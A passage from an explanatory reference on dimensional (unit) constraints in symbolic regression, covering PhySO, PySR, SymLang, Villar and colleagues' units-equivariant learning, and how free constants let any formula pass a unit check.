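In the clinic experiment, a unit constraint ruled out little, because multiplying the average consultation length by a pure number could produce any timetable. Physical laws are a better test, and constraints have produced their best results there. These laws relate quantities that have many different dimensions and mostly vary from case to case, and a correct law always has matching units on both sides. A search that respects units can therefore reject a huge number of wrong formulas without losing the right one, as long as it includes every relevant quantity.

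Symbolic regression searches for a formula that fits data. In ordinary regression, a person chooses the form of the equation, such as a straight line, and the computer only adjusts the numbers in it, whereas in symbolic regression the computer looks for the form as well. *Introduction to the Special Issue on Symbolic Regression in the Physical Sciences* (Bartlett, Desmond and colleagues, 2025) describes several uses, including finding unknown laws and replacing slow simulations with short formulas. A formula that replaces a simulation can be useful even if its parts mean nothing, but a proposed law has to connect with the rest of physics.

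Tenachi, Ibata and Diakogiannis (2023), in *Deep symbolic regression for physics guided by units constraints*, calculate that a formula 35 symbols long, built from 15 different symbols, has about 1.5 × 10⁴¹ possible arrangements. Their system, PhySO, uses units to avoid most of them.

### Which symbol can come next

Checking the units of a finished formula takes one pass through its operations. PhySO checks units while it generates the formula, which is harder. It writes each operation before its operands, and for each empty place it computes the unit exponents the missing part must have.

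Suppose we are searching for a velocity formula using a velocity v₀, a length x, a time t, addition, division and the cosine. The table shows the search building v₀ + x/t, with □ marking the place to fill next. We worked out the legal symbols from PhySO's rules.

| Formula so far | Required exponents (length, time) | Legal symbols | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| □ | (1, −1) | +, /, v₀ | + |
| □ + … | (1, −1) | +, /, v₀ | v₀ |
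| v₀ + □ | (1, −1) | +, /, v₀ | / |
| v₀ + □ / … | any | all six | x |
| v₀ + x / □ | (0, 1) | +, /, t | t |

The numerator can have any units, because the denominator can compensate for them. Once the search has chosen x as the numerator, the denominator must be a time for the fraction to be a velocity. That rules out v₀, x and the cosine, whose result is always a pure number. Addition and division are still allowed, because t + t and x/v₀ are both times. But if the formula is limited to five symbols, another operation would exceed the limit, so t is the only choice left.

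With this same set of symbols, Tenachi and colleagues count 268 formulas of up to five symbols, of which 6 have the units of a velocity. A full count made for this reference gives 411 formulas, 14 of them with those units, perhaps because it includes redundant formulas such as v₀/(x/x). By either count, units exclude more than 96% of the formulas, even with only three quantities.

### What PhySO does with the legal symbols

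PhySO writes formulas one symbol at a time using a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from each step to the next. At each step, the network assigns a probability to every symbol. PhySO then sets the probabilities of illegal symbols to zero and draws one of the remaining symbols.

In each round, the network generates 10,000 formulas. PhySO adjusts the free constants in each formula to fit the data, scores the result, and then trains the network to make the best 5% more likely. It ignores the other 95% because the aim is to find one excellent formula, not to improve the average.

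With illegal symbols blocked, an untrained network often reaches a point where it cannot complete a formula with the right units within PhySO's length limit. Tenachi, Ibata and Diakogiannis (2023), in *Physical Symbolic Optimization*, a shorter paper on the same system, report that PhySO has to discard about 90% of its formulas in the first few rounds for this reason. To help the network learn to avoid these dead ends, they also give it the required units at each step and the units of the neighbouring symbols.

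### Textbook equations as a test

The standard test for such systems is the Feynman benchmark, which consists of 100 equations from the *Feynman Lectures on Physics* and 20 from other textbooks. The system is given data computed from an equation, sometimes with added noise, and must recover the equation itself rather than a close approximation. Tenachi and colleagues excluded four equations, following the usual rules, and ran PhySO five times on each of the remaining 116, with 10,000 data points and at most a million candidate formulas per run.

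PhySO recovered the exact equation in 58.5% of runs without noise. Of the 17 other methods compared, only uDSR, which combines five search techniques, did better. With 10% noise, PhySO still succeeded in more than 53% of runs, while uDSR fell to 10.7% and another strong system, AI Feynman 2.0, fell to 0.7%.

These results show that PhySO was very good at the task in 2023, but they don't isolate the effect of units. The most similar method in the comparison, deep symbolic regression (DSR), trains a network in much the same way but without units, and it recovered about 42%. However, DSR was run with half as many candidate formulas and different training settings, and its score includes a few problems from another benchmark.

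The benchmark suits unit constraints very well. Every answer is a textbook equation with consistent units, and the inputs include constants of nature, such as the speed of light, with their units. PhySO therefore needed only free constants without units, and its rules could never exclude the right answer.

When a system without a strict unit rule fails on this benchmark, it can return something much like the senseless programs of the earlier sections. AI Feynman first tries to make its inputs dimensionless, but goes back to the original ones if that doesn't work. Tenachi and colleagues quote one of its results for an energy K, a mass m and a velocity w:

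K = arcsin(0.169 × e^(−3.142m + w))

This formula adds a velocity to a multiple of a mass, takes the exponential, and treats an angle as an energy. A reader might also mistake 3.142 for π and look for a circle in the problem.

### Switching the units off

Tenachi and colleagues ran PhySO with its unit features switched off on a separate set of six equations from physics and astronomy. PhySO uses units both to block illegal symbols and to inform the network, and the team could disable each use separately. The table gives the share of runs that recovered the exact equation.

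| Equation | Blocking and informing | Blocking only | Informing only | No units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy of a fast particle | 100% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Radial action of an orbit | 100% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Density of a dark-matter halo | 100% | 40% | 100% | 100% |
| Damped oscillation | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Newton's law of gravitation | 100% | 100% | 80% | 20% |
| Expansion of the universe | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
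| Average | 100% | 63% | 47% | 37% |

This is the clearest evidence that units help a search find the right law. The difference between 100% and 37% is large, and the search needed both features to recover the damped oscillation. When Tenachi and colleagues replaced the network with a random number generator, the search recovered 37% on average with blocking, the same as the trained network without units, and 23% without blocking.

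A constraint can also slow down a search. The halo equation is simple enough that even random search found it every time, but blocking alone reduced the success rate to 40%. The rule excluded so many formulas that PhySO had trouble reaching the few that remained.

The experiment is small, with five runs for each equation, and it uses data without noise. PhySO could not find the whole orbit equation even after ten million attempts, so Tenachi and colleagues had to split it into two parts with AI Feynman 2.0. They also gave PhySO the free constants in these equations, with their correct units. They call this a limitation because someone studying an unknown law may not know which constants it contains or what their units are. Their shorter paper adds that the need for known units largely restricts PhySO to the physical sciences.

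### Newer systems

The clinic researchers repaired rules that broke the unit constraint, and physical equations can be repaired in the same way. In *Constraining Genetic Symbolic Regression via Semantic Backpropagation*, Reissmann, Fang and colleagues (2024) explain why repair may be better than rejection. The force on an electric charge q in a field E is q × E, and an evolving population of formulas might contain the equivalent (1 × q) × E. If a mutation turns the first multiplication into an addition, the formula becomes (1 + q) × E, which adds a pure number to a charge. A strict filter would discard this formula even though it is one symbol away from the correct answer. Their method works backwards from the required units to find what each part should have been, and they report that it recovers Feynman equations more often.

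Boussif and colleagues reverse PhySO's order by generating quantities before the operations that act on them, so the units of an operation's inputs are always available when the system chooses the operation. They report that their rules make the search space much smaller, but the rules also forbid nested exponentials and other unlikely combinations, so the reduction is not due to units alone.

The noiseless Feynman benchmark is no longer a challenge. The system in *NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates* (Ibata, Tenachi and colleagues, 2026) recovered all 120 equations exactly, from 4,000 data points each and in a median time of six minutes on one processor core. It first fits a neural network to the data so accurately that the network's derivatives show how the unknown equation splits into simpler parts. With 10% noise, it recovered between 45% and 52% of the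 equations, depending on how it chose among candidates. This is no better than PhySO's 2023 result.

NestyNet also checks units across the whole formula, which catches problems that testing each operation separately would miss. Suppose the answer must be an area, and only two of the five inputs, x₁ and x₃, have units, both of them lengths. Replacing them with their ratio x₁/x₃ is legal in itself, but every remaining input would then be a pure number, so the formula could not produce an area. NestyNet treats the exponents in the whole formula as unknowns in a set of linear equations and rejects the ratio when the equations have no solution. This usually takes less than a millisecond and avoids a computationally intensive attempt to fit the data.

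All of the benchmark runs were given the units, so they don't show how many equations NestyNet would have recovered without them. Much of NestyNet's success must come from splitting the equations, because PhySO had the same unit information and recovered far fewer.

### Units as a choice of description

Unit rules belong to a larger class of constraints, which arise from the choices people must make when recording data, such as the units, the direction of the coordinate axes and the order in which to list things. These choices don't affect what happens in the world, so a model should give equivalent answers whichever ones people make. Villar, Hogg and colleagues (2023), in *Towards fully covariant machine learning*, call this a passive symmetry and argue that models should respect it exactly.

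They contrast passive symmetries, which need no experiment because they are "exact and true by definition", with active symmetries, which are facts about the world and need evidence. Turning the coordinate axes cannot change how a protein folds, but turning the protein might, because gravity pulls in a particular direction. Only an experiment can show that gravity makes no noticeable difference.

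The bin-packing program c14 broke two passive symmetries, since its decisions depended on the unit of size and on the order of the bins in the list. Anyone who thinks in terms of invariance looks for both faults, because they check whether a program's behaviour depends on choices people made when writing down the data.

A decision respects the symmetry by staying the same, but an output with units has to change in step with the inputs. Consider a model that calculates a time and an energy from a mass, a length and an acceleration. If its user switches from seconds to fifths of a second, the number for the acceleration is divided by 25, while those for mass and length stay the same. The number for the time should then be multiplied by 5, and the number for the energy divided by 25. In *Dimensionless machine learning*, Villar, Yao and colleagues (2022) call a model "units equivariant" if its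 outputs always change with the units in this way.

### A pendulum and the Buckingham Pi theorem

According to the Buckingham Pi theorem, which Edgar Buckingham published in 1914, a relationship respects units if and only if it can be written in terms of dimensionless combinations of the quantities involved. A model built from these combinations therefore respects units. The number of independent combinations equals the number of quantities minus the number of independent units.

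Take a pendulum with a bob of mass m on a string of length L, where gravity produces an acceleration g. We want the time t that it takes to swing back and forth once. Suppose that t is a product of powers of the other quantities:

t = C × mᵃ × Lᵇ × gᶜ

where C is a pure number. The left side has no kilograms, so a = 0. It has no metres, and both L and g contain one metre, so b + c = 0. It has one second, and g contains seconds to the power −2, so −2c = 1. This gives c = −1/2 and b = 1/2, and therefore

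t = C × √(L/g)

A pendulum's period t, length L and mass, together with gravitational acceleration g, are four quantities with three independent units. They form only one dimensionless combination, t²g/L, and the units alone exclude the mass from it. If no other quantity affects the period, this combination must be the same for every pendulum, so t = C√(L/g). One measurement is enough to find C, which is about 6.28 for small swings.

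If the starting angle also matters, it adds a fifth quantity, which is already a pure number. C can then depend on the angle, and the theorem doesn't determine how. A learning system would still have to find that relationship from data, but as a function of one variable instead of four.

The count of units includes only independent ones. Three velocities involve metres and seconds, but always as metres per second, so they have one independent unit. That leaves two independent dimensionless combinations, such as the ratios of the second and third velocities to the first.

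Villar and colleagues turned this into a general method. They convert the inputs into dimensionless combinations, train any model on these, and multiply its output by a combination that has the right units. This guarantees that the results stay consistent when the units change, but it does not make the model readable, since the model can be a neural network.

Tenachi and colleagues object that converting inputs to pure numbers discards information a search for formulas could use. For example, a search for Newton's law of gravitation that tracks units can subtract a position only from another position. If it first divides all positions by one of the positions, and all masses by one of the masses, every input becomes a pure number. It can then subtract a ratio of lengths from a ratio of masses, which makes no physical sense. Both approaches produce formulas with consistent units, but tracking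 units during the search rules out more meaningless formulas.

### Predictions outside the training range

In their first experiment, Villar and colleagues looked for an equation for the energy of a bob swinging on a spring. They built candidate terms by multiplying and dividing powers of nine quantities, such as the mass, the stiffness of the spring and the bob's momentum. Even with small powers there were 187,500 terms, but only 286 were dimensionless, so the units constraint removed 99.8% of them.

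A regression on the 286 terms found the exact formula for the energy, in one version from only 128 examples. The full list of terms was too large for a comparison, so a second regression used the 286 terms plus 500 randomly chosen terms with units. It failed to find the formula, and its squared error on new cases was about ten times as large. Both regressions included the correct terms, so the extra candidates alone caused the failure.

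The second experiment used two such pendulums joined together, whose motion is hard to predict. Villar and colleagues trained two neural networks of equal size to predict it, using 30,000 examples in which the masses, lengths and spring stiffnesses all lay between 1 and 2. One network received ordinary inputs and the other dimensionless ones. The table gives their average relative errors on three sets of new cases.

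| Test cases | Ordinary inputs | Dimensionless inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Same range as in training | 0.0055 | 0.0061 |
| Everything involving mass multiplied by 3 to 7 | 0.3669 | 0.0089 |
| Masses, lengths and stiffnesses between 1 and 5 | 0.1885 | 0.0435 |

Within the training range, dimensionless inputs made no real difference. In the second row they reduced the error by a factor of 41, but this result was almost inevitable because multiplying every quantity that involves mass by the same factor is equivalent to changing the unit of mass. The network with dimensionless inputs therefore received exactly the same numbers as before. Its error rose slightly only because the error measure adds positions to momenta and so depends on units, as Villar and colleagues acknowledge.

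The third row is more informative because the new systems were physically different from the training examples. Dimensionless inputs reduced the error by a factor of about four, but the predictions were still unreliable, with an error seven times as large as within the training range.

A third experiment used a simulation of plants in a dry landscape to test predictions of the average plant density after 200 days from quantities such as rainfall and the rate at which water soaks into the soil. A linear regression on the original quantities and their inverses had a mean squared error of 26.3. With dimensionless combinations, the error fell to 12.6, even though the regression had fewer inputs. The test cases came from the same range as the training cases, so a unit constraint can also help within the training range.

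Villar and colleagues also had to decide whether to treat litres and metres as independent units. A thousand litres make a cubic metre, so a strict system would treat volumes of water as lengths cubed. They kept the two units separate because in this problem nobody converts an amount of water into a distance along the ground. The sixteen original quantities then had four independent units, which left twelve dimensionless combinations. Merging litres with cubic metres would have left thirteen, by the counting rule above, and the extra one could have compared the depth of water in the soil with the width of the landscape. Someone who understands the problem has to make this choice, as with "kg N/ha" and "kg/ha" in the fertiliser data.

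### Finding a true law and noticing a wrong one

Unit constraints could make a search more likely to find the true law, and could make it easier for scientists to notice that a proposed law is wrong. The evidence supports the first benefit much better than the second. In PhySO's tests without units and in the spring experiment, the same method succeeded much more often when it could use units. These tests all used problems with known answers and gave the search every input and constant the answer required.

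The best example of the second benefit comes from the history of physics. A hot object gives off light of many wavelengths, and by 1900 physicists wanted a formula for the intensity at each wavelength λ and temperature T. They knew of two relevant constants, the speed of light c and Boltzmann's constant k, which links temperature to energy. These four quantities have four independent units, so no dimensionless combination exists, and the only formula with the right units is

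intensity = C × c × k × T / λ⁴

A model that respects units can adjust only the number C. With C = 2 the formula fits long wavelengths very well, but no value of C fits short ones. The failure shows that the formula is missing a quantity, which Max Planck introduced as the constant now named after him.

In 2022, Villar and colleagues presented this example as a limitation because their method could not discover a missing constant. The following year, they tested whether a model could find one. They generated noisy intensities from Planck's formula and compared three neural networks. A network with unit constraints and only the four known quantities could not fit the data. A network without unit constraints did better but did not reveal that a constant was missing. The best predictions came from a network with unit constraints that could also fit one additional constant and its units.

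The constant it chose has the same units as ck/h², where h is Planck's constant. Solving for h gives about 5.1 × 10⁻³⁴ by this reference's calculation, 23% below the true value. This error is not important, because the network could compensate for any purely numerical factor elsewhere. The units are better evidence than the value. The search allowed only exponents of −1, 0 and 1, which gives 81 possible sets of units. By this reference's count, ten of them would have let the network express the right law, and each of the ten combines some power of h with c and k.

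In a similar second experiment, Villar and colleagues trained a model of the double pendulum that had to give equivalent answers for every choice of coordinate axes, but they did not give it the direction of gravity. When they let the model learn one additional direction, the result was within 0.00016 radians of the true direction of gravity.

In both experiments, the researchers knew what was missing, and the constraint left the model little freedom to compensate for it. The physics of hot objects is unusual in allowing only one number to vary. If a problem has even one dimensionless input, a formula can apply any function to that input without breaking a unit rule, so a wrong law can fit the data very well.

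This happened when Tenachi and colleagues applied PhySO to real observations of exploding stars, which astronomers use to measure how fast the universe has expanded at different times. The input x is a pure number that equals 1 today and is larger for earlier times. The accepted law for the expansion rate H is

H² = H₀² × (Ωx³ + 1 − Ω)

where H₀ is the present rate and Ω is the share of matter in the universe. PhySO found four formulas that fit the data better, none of them longer than this one. The best was

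H² = K² × √(θ² + log(θ + x))

with fitted constants K and θ. All four have consistent units, because a constant like K supplies the units and everything else is a pure number.

The formulas also give absurd results at x = 1, which represents the present day. Two of them give an expansion rate of zero, and the other two, including the best one, require the square root of a negative number, according to a calculation made for this reference with the published constants. Tenachi and colleagues did not propose any of them as a new law. They pointed out that the data are noisy and contain too many nearby stars, and that the search ignored other kinds of observation. The formulas are short enough for anyone to test at x = 1, but seeing why that value matters requires knowing what x stands for, which a unit check does not take into account.

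Ibata and colleagues had a milder version of the problem with data on rotating galaxies. NestyNet found that the acceleration of matter in a galaxy depends on a weighted sum of the accelerations due to its gas and its stars. The sum makes physical sense, since gas and stars attract matter in the same way. But when they compared five formulas for how the total acceleration depends on this sum, the errors on galaxies not used in the search ranged from 0.106 to 0.116, with an uncertainty of 0.022. They could not choose between the formulas using either the units or the data, so they reported a family of possible laws.

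## How free constants and rescaling let any formula pass a unit check

The wrong formulas for the expansion of the universe had consistent units because fitted constants supplied the missing units. Any formula can pass a unit check if a person or a search is allowed to add constants with suitable units, which is a general objection to such checks. A unit constraint might then only move the incoherence from a subtraction to a constant.

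### Making a senseless rule consistent

Take an invented rule about a distance x in metres and a time y in seconds:

`x − y < 3`

For 10 metres and 8 seconds the difference is 2, so the condition holds. If someone records the distance in centimetres, the difference becomes 1000 − 8 = 992 and the condition fails. The repair is to write the rule as

x − (1 metre per second) × y < 3 metres

In centimetres, the speed becomes 100 centimetres per second and the limit 300 centimetres. The left side is 1000 − 800 = 200, so the condition holds again. In every unit, the new rule makes the same decisions that the old one made in its original units. It therefore passes the rescaling test, and it contains no unit errors.

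The same repair works for any rule whose results are well defined in some fixed set of units. Dividing x by 1 metre and y by 1 second gives pure numbers, which a formula can then use in any way, such as log(x / 1 metre) + cos(y / 1 second). Constants of 1 metre, 1 kilogram and 1 second are enough to make every formula about masses, lengths, times, speeds and forces pass a unit check.

Percy Bridgman's 1922 book *Dimensional Analysis* calls an equation complete if it holds whatever the size of the units. An incomplete equation can still describe the facts correctly, and "every adequate equation can be made complete in a very simple way", by attaching a constant with units to each measured quantity. Bridgman concluded that requiring completeness is no real restriction, though it makes people examine the constants more carefully.

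Good laws also need constants with units to pass the check. An object dropped from rest falls 4.9 × t² metres in t seconds, and the units match only if the 4.9 is in metres per second squared. People accept this because 4.9 is half the acceleration due to gravity. But the algebra is the same as for the invented rule, so a checker that uses only units cannot distinguish the 4.9 from that rule's 1 metre per second.

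### The list of constants decides

How much a unit check excludes therefore depends on which constants a formula may use. The table, derived for this reference from the Pi theorem, shows this for yes-or-no rules about positive x and y.

| Constants available | Rules that can pass |
|---|---|
| pure numbers only | none that depends on x or y |
| pure numbers and a speed | any rule about the ratio x/y |
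| pure numbers and a length | any rule about x alone |
| pure numbers, a length and a speed | any rule at all |

In the last row, dividing the length by the speed gives a time, so the constants can cancel both metres and seconds. In general, a unit check rules out no behaviour if multiplying and dividing the constants can produce every unit the inputs have.

Villar and colleagues express the same idea in terms of symmetry. If a model leaves out a fixed quantity, its results need to hold only under changes that keep that quantity the same. For example, a constant speed of 1 metre per second keeps its value if someone switches from metres to kilometres and from seconds to thousands of seconds at the same time, so a rule with only that constant must still hold after both switches. If the rule also has a constant length, no change of units keeps both values the same, so this requirement no longer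 constrains the rule.

### Constants that take any unit they need

PySR, an open-source program for symbolic regression, puts its users in the last row of the table by default. PySR's *Toy Examples with Code* demonstrates the unit check on Newton's law of gravitation, F = GMm/r². The data contain random values for the two masses M and m and for the distance r, but not for the gravitational constant G. To illustrate a formula that passes, the page prints

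F = 2.6353 × 10⁻²² × M

with a mark after the number to show that its units are free. Here the constant has to be an acceleration. The formula passes even though it leaves out the distance and one of the masses.

The printed constant appears to be a typical value of everything the formula omits, based on a calculation made for this reference. In the example, m lies between 10 and 110 kg, and r between 0.1 and 1.1 Earth radii. At the middle values, 60 kg and 0.6 Earth radii, Gm/r² is 2.7 × 10⁻²² metres per second squared, within 4% of the constant.

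PySR has an option that allows only pure numbers as constants. This option would reject this formula, but it would also reject Newton's law. The unit of force contains seconds and the units of M, m and r do not, so no formula built from these inputs and pure numbers can have the unit of force. The user would have to supply G as an input, which someone looking for an unknown law cannot do.

According to PySR's *API Reference*, this option is off by default. The unit check adds a penalty of 1000 to the loss, the error measure that the search tries to reduce. Since the default loss is the average squared error, the strength of the penalty depends on the unit of the output. Suppose a formula with a unit error predicts durations to within about 100 seconds, and a consistent one to within about 110 seconds. Their losses are 10,000 + 1000 = 11,000 and 12,100, so the inconsistent formula has the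 lower loss. If the durations are in hours, both squared errors are below 0.001, and the penalty of 1000 gives the inconsistent formula a far higher loss. Users can raise the penalty, and the gravitation example sets it to 100,000.

A unit check can also skip the last step of building a formula. *DISCOVER* (Gajera, Sotoudeh and colleagues, 2026) presents a program for materials science and related fields that tracks units while it builds candidate terms and discards the invalid ones. The program then predicts the target with a weighted sum of a few terms, using weights fitted to the data. If the terms have different units, the weights must carry units that give every weighted term the same units. Each of the three terms in the bin-packing score of c14 has consistent units on its own, so the whole score would pass if each term had a weight.

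Even a neural network can pass a unit check if its weights are allowed to carry units. Villar and colleagues point out that they implicitly do, because most of the functions inside a network make sense only for pure numbers. A weight that multiplies a velocity must therefore have units of inverse velocity. If someone converted the weights whenever the inputs changed units, a network with a million weights would be dimensionally consistent but no easier to audit.

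PhySO is stricter, because the user must fix the units of its free constants in advance. The documentation for the current physo software, *Features and Options*, describes separate settings for the units of the inputs, the output and the constants, so the user in effect chooses which row of the table applies.

Choosing well takes some knowledge of the answer. Tenachi and colleagues illustrate free constants with a formula for the gravitational potential in a galaxy:

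Φ = ½v₀² × ln(R_c² + R² + z²/q²)

Here R and z are distances, and the constants v₀, R_c and q are a speed, a length and a pure number. As printed, the formula takes the logarithm of a squared length, which PhySO's own rules forbid. The physics is still sound because only differences in potential matter, and changing the unit of length shifts the potential by the same amount everywhere. Dividing the bracket by R_c² makes the formula satisfy the rules without changing any force. If the user had not thought to include a constant length, the search could not have written the law.

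### Scales taken from the data

Another way to satisfy a unit check is to remove the units before the search begins. *Symmetry-Constrained Language-Guided Program Synthesis for Discovering Governing Equations* (Baig and Gillani, 2026) describes SymLang, a system that searches for equations that describe how something changes over time. SymLang first divides every variable by a typical scale calculated from the data, such as the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the values). Baig and Gillani write that every admissible expression is then dimensionless. But if every variable is a pure number, the rule that added terms must have the same units cannot reject any expression.

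They also report that SymLang's constraints remove 71.3% of candidate formulas before any fitting, and they credit the unit rules with most of this. The unit rules can do this only if the system keeps the original units after the division. The formal definition of its grammar suggests that it does, because every symbol carries exponents for mass, length, time, temperature and current. In that case the division mainly keeps the numbers at a convenient size. If a system instead treated its rescaled variables as dimensionless, unit rules would not help it rule out formulas.

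The courier firm from the first section shows what such a system could accept. Suppose the interquartile range is 6 kg for the parcels' weights and 4 km for their distances, and a search returns this rule:

`if weight / 6 kg − distance / 4 km > 0.5, send the van`

Both terms are pure numbers, so the rule passes a unit check. It also passes the rescaling test, because switching to metres multiplies the distance and its scale by the same factor. But it still subtracts a distance from a weight, and it now treats a kilometre as equivalent to 1.5 kg because of how widely last year's parcels happened to be spread.

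If the firm recalculates the scales each year, the vehicle a parcel gets depends on the other parcels. A 12 kg parcel going 8 km scores 2 − 2 = 0 and gets a bicycle. After the firm wins more distant customers and the interquartile range of the distances rises to 8 km, the same parcel scores 2 − 1 = 1 and gets the van. If the firm keeps the old scales instead, they are two more constants with units.

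Separate scales can also complicate a simple law. Suppose the distances, speeds and times in a dataset have interquartile ranges of 100 metres, 2 metres per second and 20 seconds. For an object moving at a steady speed, distance equals speed times time. In the rescaled variables, distance equals 0.4 times speed times time, because 2 × 20 / 100 = 0.4. The 0.4 only describes the dataset, but a reader might look for a physical reason for it.

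Villar and colleagues suggest avoiding this by picking one scale for each basic unit and deriving the other scales from those. With a length scale of 100 metres and a time scale of 20 seconds, speeds are divided by 5 metres per second, and the law keeps its original form. This removes the spurious 0.4 but does not restore the unit check.

SymLang also takes some of its other constraints from the data. For example, if a measure of asymmetry in the recorded data is below 0.05, it requires a formula to change sign when its input does. A constraint derived from the training data offers little protection against a coincidence in that data, although the symmetry may well be real.

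### Units guessed by a language model

Many datasets come without complete units. *InsightSR* (Ling, Cun and Chen, 2026) adds guidance from a language model to a PySR search. When the description of the data does not settle a variable's unit, the language model infers a likely one from the context and from the physical role of the quantity to be predicted. The inferred units then constrain the rest of the search.

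This could make a check stricter than it would be with the original labels. For example, a model with some knowledge of agronomy might assign separate units to nitrogen and dry matter, which would rule out the fertiliser program's subtraction of one from the other.

The inference can also be circular. Suppose a dataset lists the force on a spring, the distance it has stretched and an unlabelled number k. A model that recognises the textbook law, force = k × stretch, will probably give k the unit newtons per metre. The law then passes the check because the model chose the unit that makes it pass. If k were really the thickness of the wire, the same formula would still pass. A wrong guess can exclude the true law too, because the unit stays fixed while the search runs.

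Ling and colleagues report that InsightSR exactly recovered 95% of the 100 equations from the *Feynman Lectures on Physics*, which shows that the system as a whole works well on known physics. But a language model is most likely to recognise the variables in textbook problems, so the score is weak evidence that it would guess the right units for an unknown law.

The published pseudocode also omits the units from the step that adds new columns to the data, such as the sine of an existing input. That step receives a description of the problem, but only the step that proposes outlines of formulas receives the units. The sine of a length could therefore enter the search as a ready-made variable.

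### What a written constant makes possible

The objection is correct that a formula can always be made consistent, but a constant is easier to investigate once someone has written it down.

The constant in the PySR formula F = 2.6353 × 10⁻²² × M has units of acceleration, so a physicist can ask what is accelerating and why its rate is always the same. Repeating the search with values of m twice as large would roughly double the constant, showing that the force depends on m. Physicists treated the constant in Planck's law as a quantity to explain and to measure in other experiments, and they found that it applies to much more than the light from hot objects.

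The physo software supports such comparisons by searching for one formula that fits several datasets, with some constants shared and others specific to each dataset. A courier company could use it to fit "weight − c × distance" to the records of ten towns. If c differed widely between towns, it would evidently describe where each town's customers live. A similar c in every town would be better evidence for the rule, though not conclusive, since all ten depots might share the same habits.

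None of this is possible for an unwritten 1, such as the 1 kg/ha of nitrogen per day in the fertiliser program. Once someone writes it out, an agronomist can reject it without running the program.

Villar and colleagues note that even when people look for a missing constant, they may be unable to identify what is missing if the problem lacks more than one constant or lacks inputs that vary. For example, if two unknown constants occur only as a product, the data determine the product but not either factor.

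### A mixed sum that makes sense

Engineers often use formulas that add different kinds of quantities, and some of these formulas are among the best understood in their field. A standard exercise is to keep a pole upright on a cart by pushing the cart back and forth. A simple controller computes the push as

force = k₁ × angle + k₂ × angular speed

The angle, measured in radians from the vertical, is a pure number, while the angular speed is a number per second. For the sum to be a force, k₁ must be in newtons and k₂ in newton-seconds.

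Both constants have a meaning that follows from the mechanics. Let the cart have mass M, and treat the pole as a light rod of length ℓ with a small weight on top. For small angles, the following equation holds, as derived for this reference:

angular acceleration = [(g − k₁/M) × angle − (k₂/M) × angular speed] / ℓ

Gravity, g, makes a leaning pole lean further. The controller can bring it back only if k₁ is greater than M × g, the weight of the cart. The second term always opposes the motion, as friction does, so k₂ determines how quickly the swinging dies down.

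With a cart of 1 kg, a pole of 0.5 metres and k₁ = 20 newtons, the pole returns to the vertical without swinging past it if k₂ = 2M × √(ℓ × (k₁/M − g)), which is about 4.5 newton-seconds. The controller can then be written as

force = 20 newtons × (angle + 0.23 seconds × angular speed)

The bracketed expression is the angle the pole will reach in 0.23 seconds if it keeps moving at its current speed. Adding an angle to an angular speed therefore makes sense if the constant multiplying the speed is a time.

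A unit check can't distinguish the 0.23 seconds from the courier's 1.5 kg per kilometre. An engineer can, because mechanics gives a formula for recalculating k₂ when the equipment changes, and there is no such formula for the courier's constant. For a pole of 2 metres, the formula gives k₂ as 9.0 newton-seconds.

The same reasoning can help with a rule whose constant is hidden. If a search found the policy "push right when angle + angular speed > 0", the hidden constant would be a factor of 1 second multiplying the angular speed. With that factor written out, the engineer can see that the policy acts on a forecast of the angle one second ahead, and can check by calculation or testing whether that interval is sensible for this pole.

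### Charging for constants

A search can discourage needless constants by penalizing each one. SymLang scores a formula partly by its description length, the number of bits needed to write it down. Each fitted constant adds log₂(10 / 10⁻⁶), or about 23 bits, which is enough to specify a number up to 10 in steps of a millionth. Each symbol also adds the logarithm of the number of options at that point, or about 3 bits if there are ten.

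By this count, x − y takes about 10 bits and its repaired version, x − c × y, takes about 40. If a unit check forbids the first version, a search needs the extra bits to mix a distance with a time, which gives an advantage to formulas that need no such constant. Without a unit check, counting bits favors x − y over the repaired version, because leaving the constant out makes the formula shorter. Description length therefore complements a unit check but cannot replace it.

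The penalty for adding a constant also weakens as the data grow. If a bit of length counts as much as a bit of improved fit, a calculation made for this reference shows that an extra constant offsets its 23 bits by reducing the squared error by 28% with 100 data points, 3.2% with 1,000 and 0.03% with 100,000. Baig and Gillani choose the penalty's weight by testing on data held back from the fit, so these figures are only a guide. PySR's default penalty is much smaller, since a constant adds no more to a formula's complexity than a variable does.

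A fixed penalty per constant also depends on constants having a convenient size. Planck's constant in standard units, 6.6 × 10⁻³⁴, would become zero if rounded to the nearest millionth. SymLang avoids this by rescaling the variables first, but that reintroduces the scales taken from the data.

No penalty of this kind depends on what a constant stands for. The gravitational constant adds as many bits as a number that compensates for a missing variable. SymLang usefully flags constants that the data barely determine. It is reasonable to distrust such a constant, as with a weight limit that could lie anywhere between 5 and 12 kg. But data can also determine an accidental constant very precisely.

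### When a unit check excludes something

*Dimensional Explanations* (2013) sets out the main condition for dimensional reasoning to teach us a good deal, which is that we have identified all the relevant quantities, including constants with units. Its example is a force F that depends only on a mass m, an angular speed ω and a radius r, such as the force that keeps an object moving in a circle. The unit of force contains seconds to the power −2, and of the three quantities only ω has a unit containing seconds, so F must be proportional to ω², not to ω or ω³.

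The conclusion no longer holds if the search can add a constant τ with units of time. Then F = mrω/τ and F = mrω³τ both pass, along with infinitely many others. The check can exclude formulas only if the constants are limited before the search starts and cannot cancel every unit in the inputs. The units should also come from how the quantities were measured, not from the formula people hope to find.

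Treating more units as independent can make a unit check stricter. *Dimensional Analysis* argues that a quantity has no single true dimension, because its dimension depends on how people choose to measure it. If force had its own basic unit, for instance, the check would catch more senseless formulas, but it would also reject force = mass × acceleration until someone added a constant to convert between the two sides. Each extra independent unit raises the number of constants that a correct formula may need.

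Even a search with free constants can benefit from a check if one constant appears in several places. A demonstration in physo's documentation fits data that mostly follow 0.5 × cos(3.7t), without declaring any units. The search returned

y = sin(c₂ + c₃² × (2c₂ + 2c₃ + t)) / c₃

With the fitted values, this equals 0.519 × sin(3.706t + 26.66), which is close to the target. The documentation's comparison rounds to one decimal place, so the two count as equivalent. But c₃, about 1.925, sets both the height of the wave, 1/c₃, and its frequency, c₃². In the original function, height and frequency are unrelated. One constant can set both only because 1/√3.7 happens to be about 0.52. A similar coincidence let one threshold set the timing of two doses in the fertiliser program. Changing c₃ to raise the frequency to 8 would also reduce the height to 0.35.

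If t were in seconds and y a pure number, a unit check would reject this formula whatever unit c₃ had. The formula adds c₃ to t, so c₃ would have to be a time, but 1/c₃ also sets the height of y, so c₃ would have to be a pure number. The search would need separate constants for the height and the frequency, which a person could then change independently.

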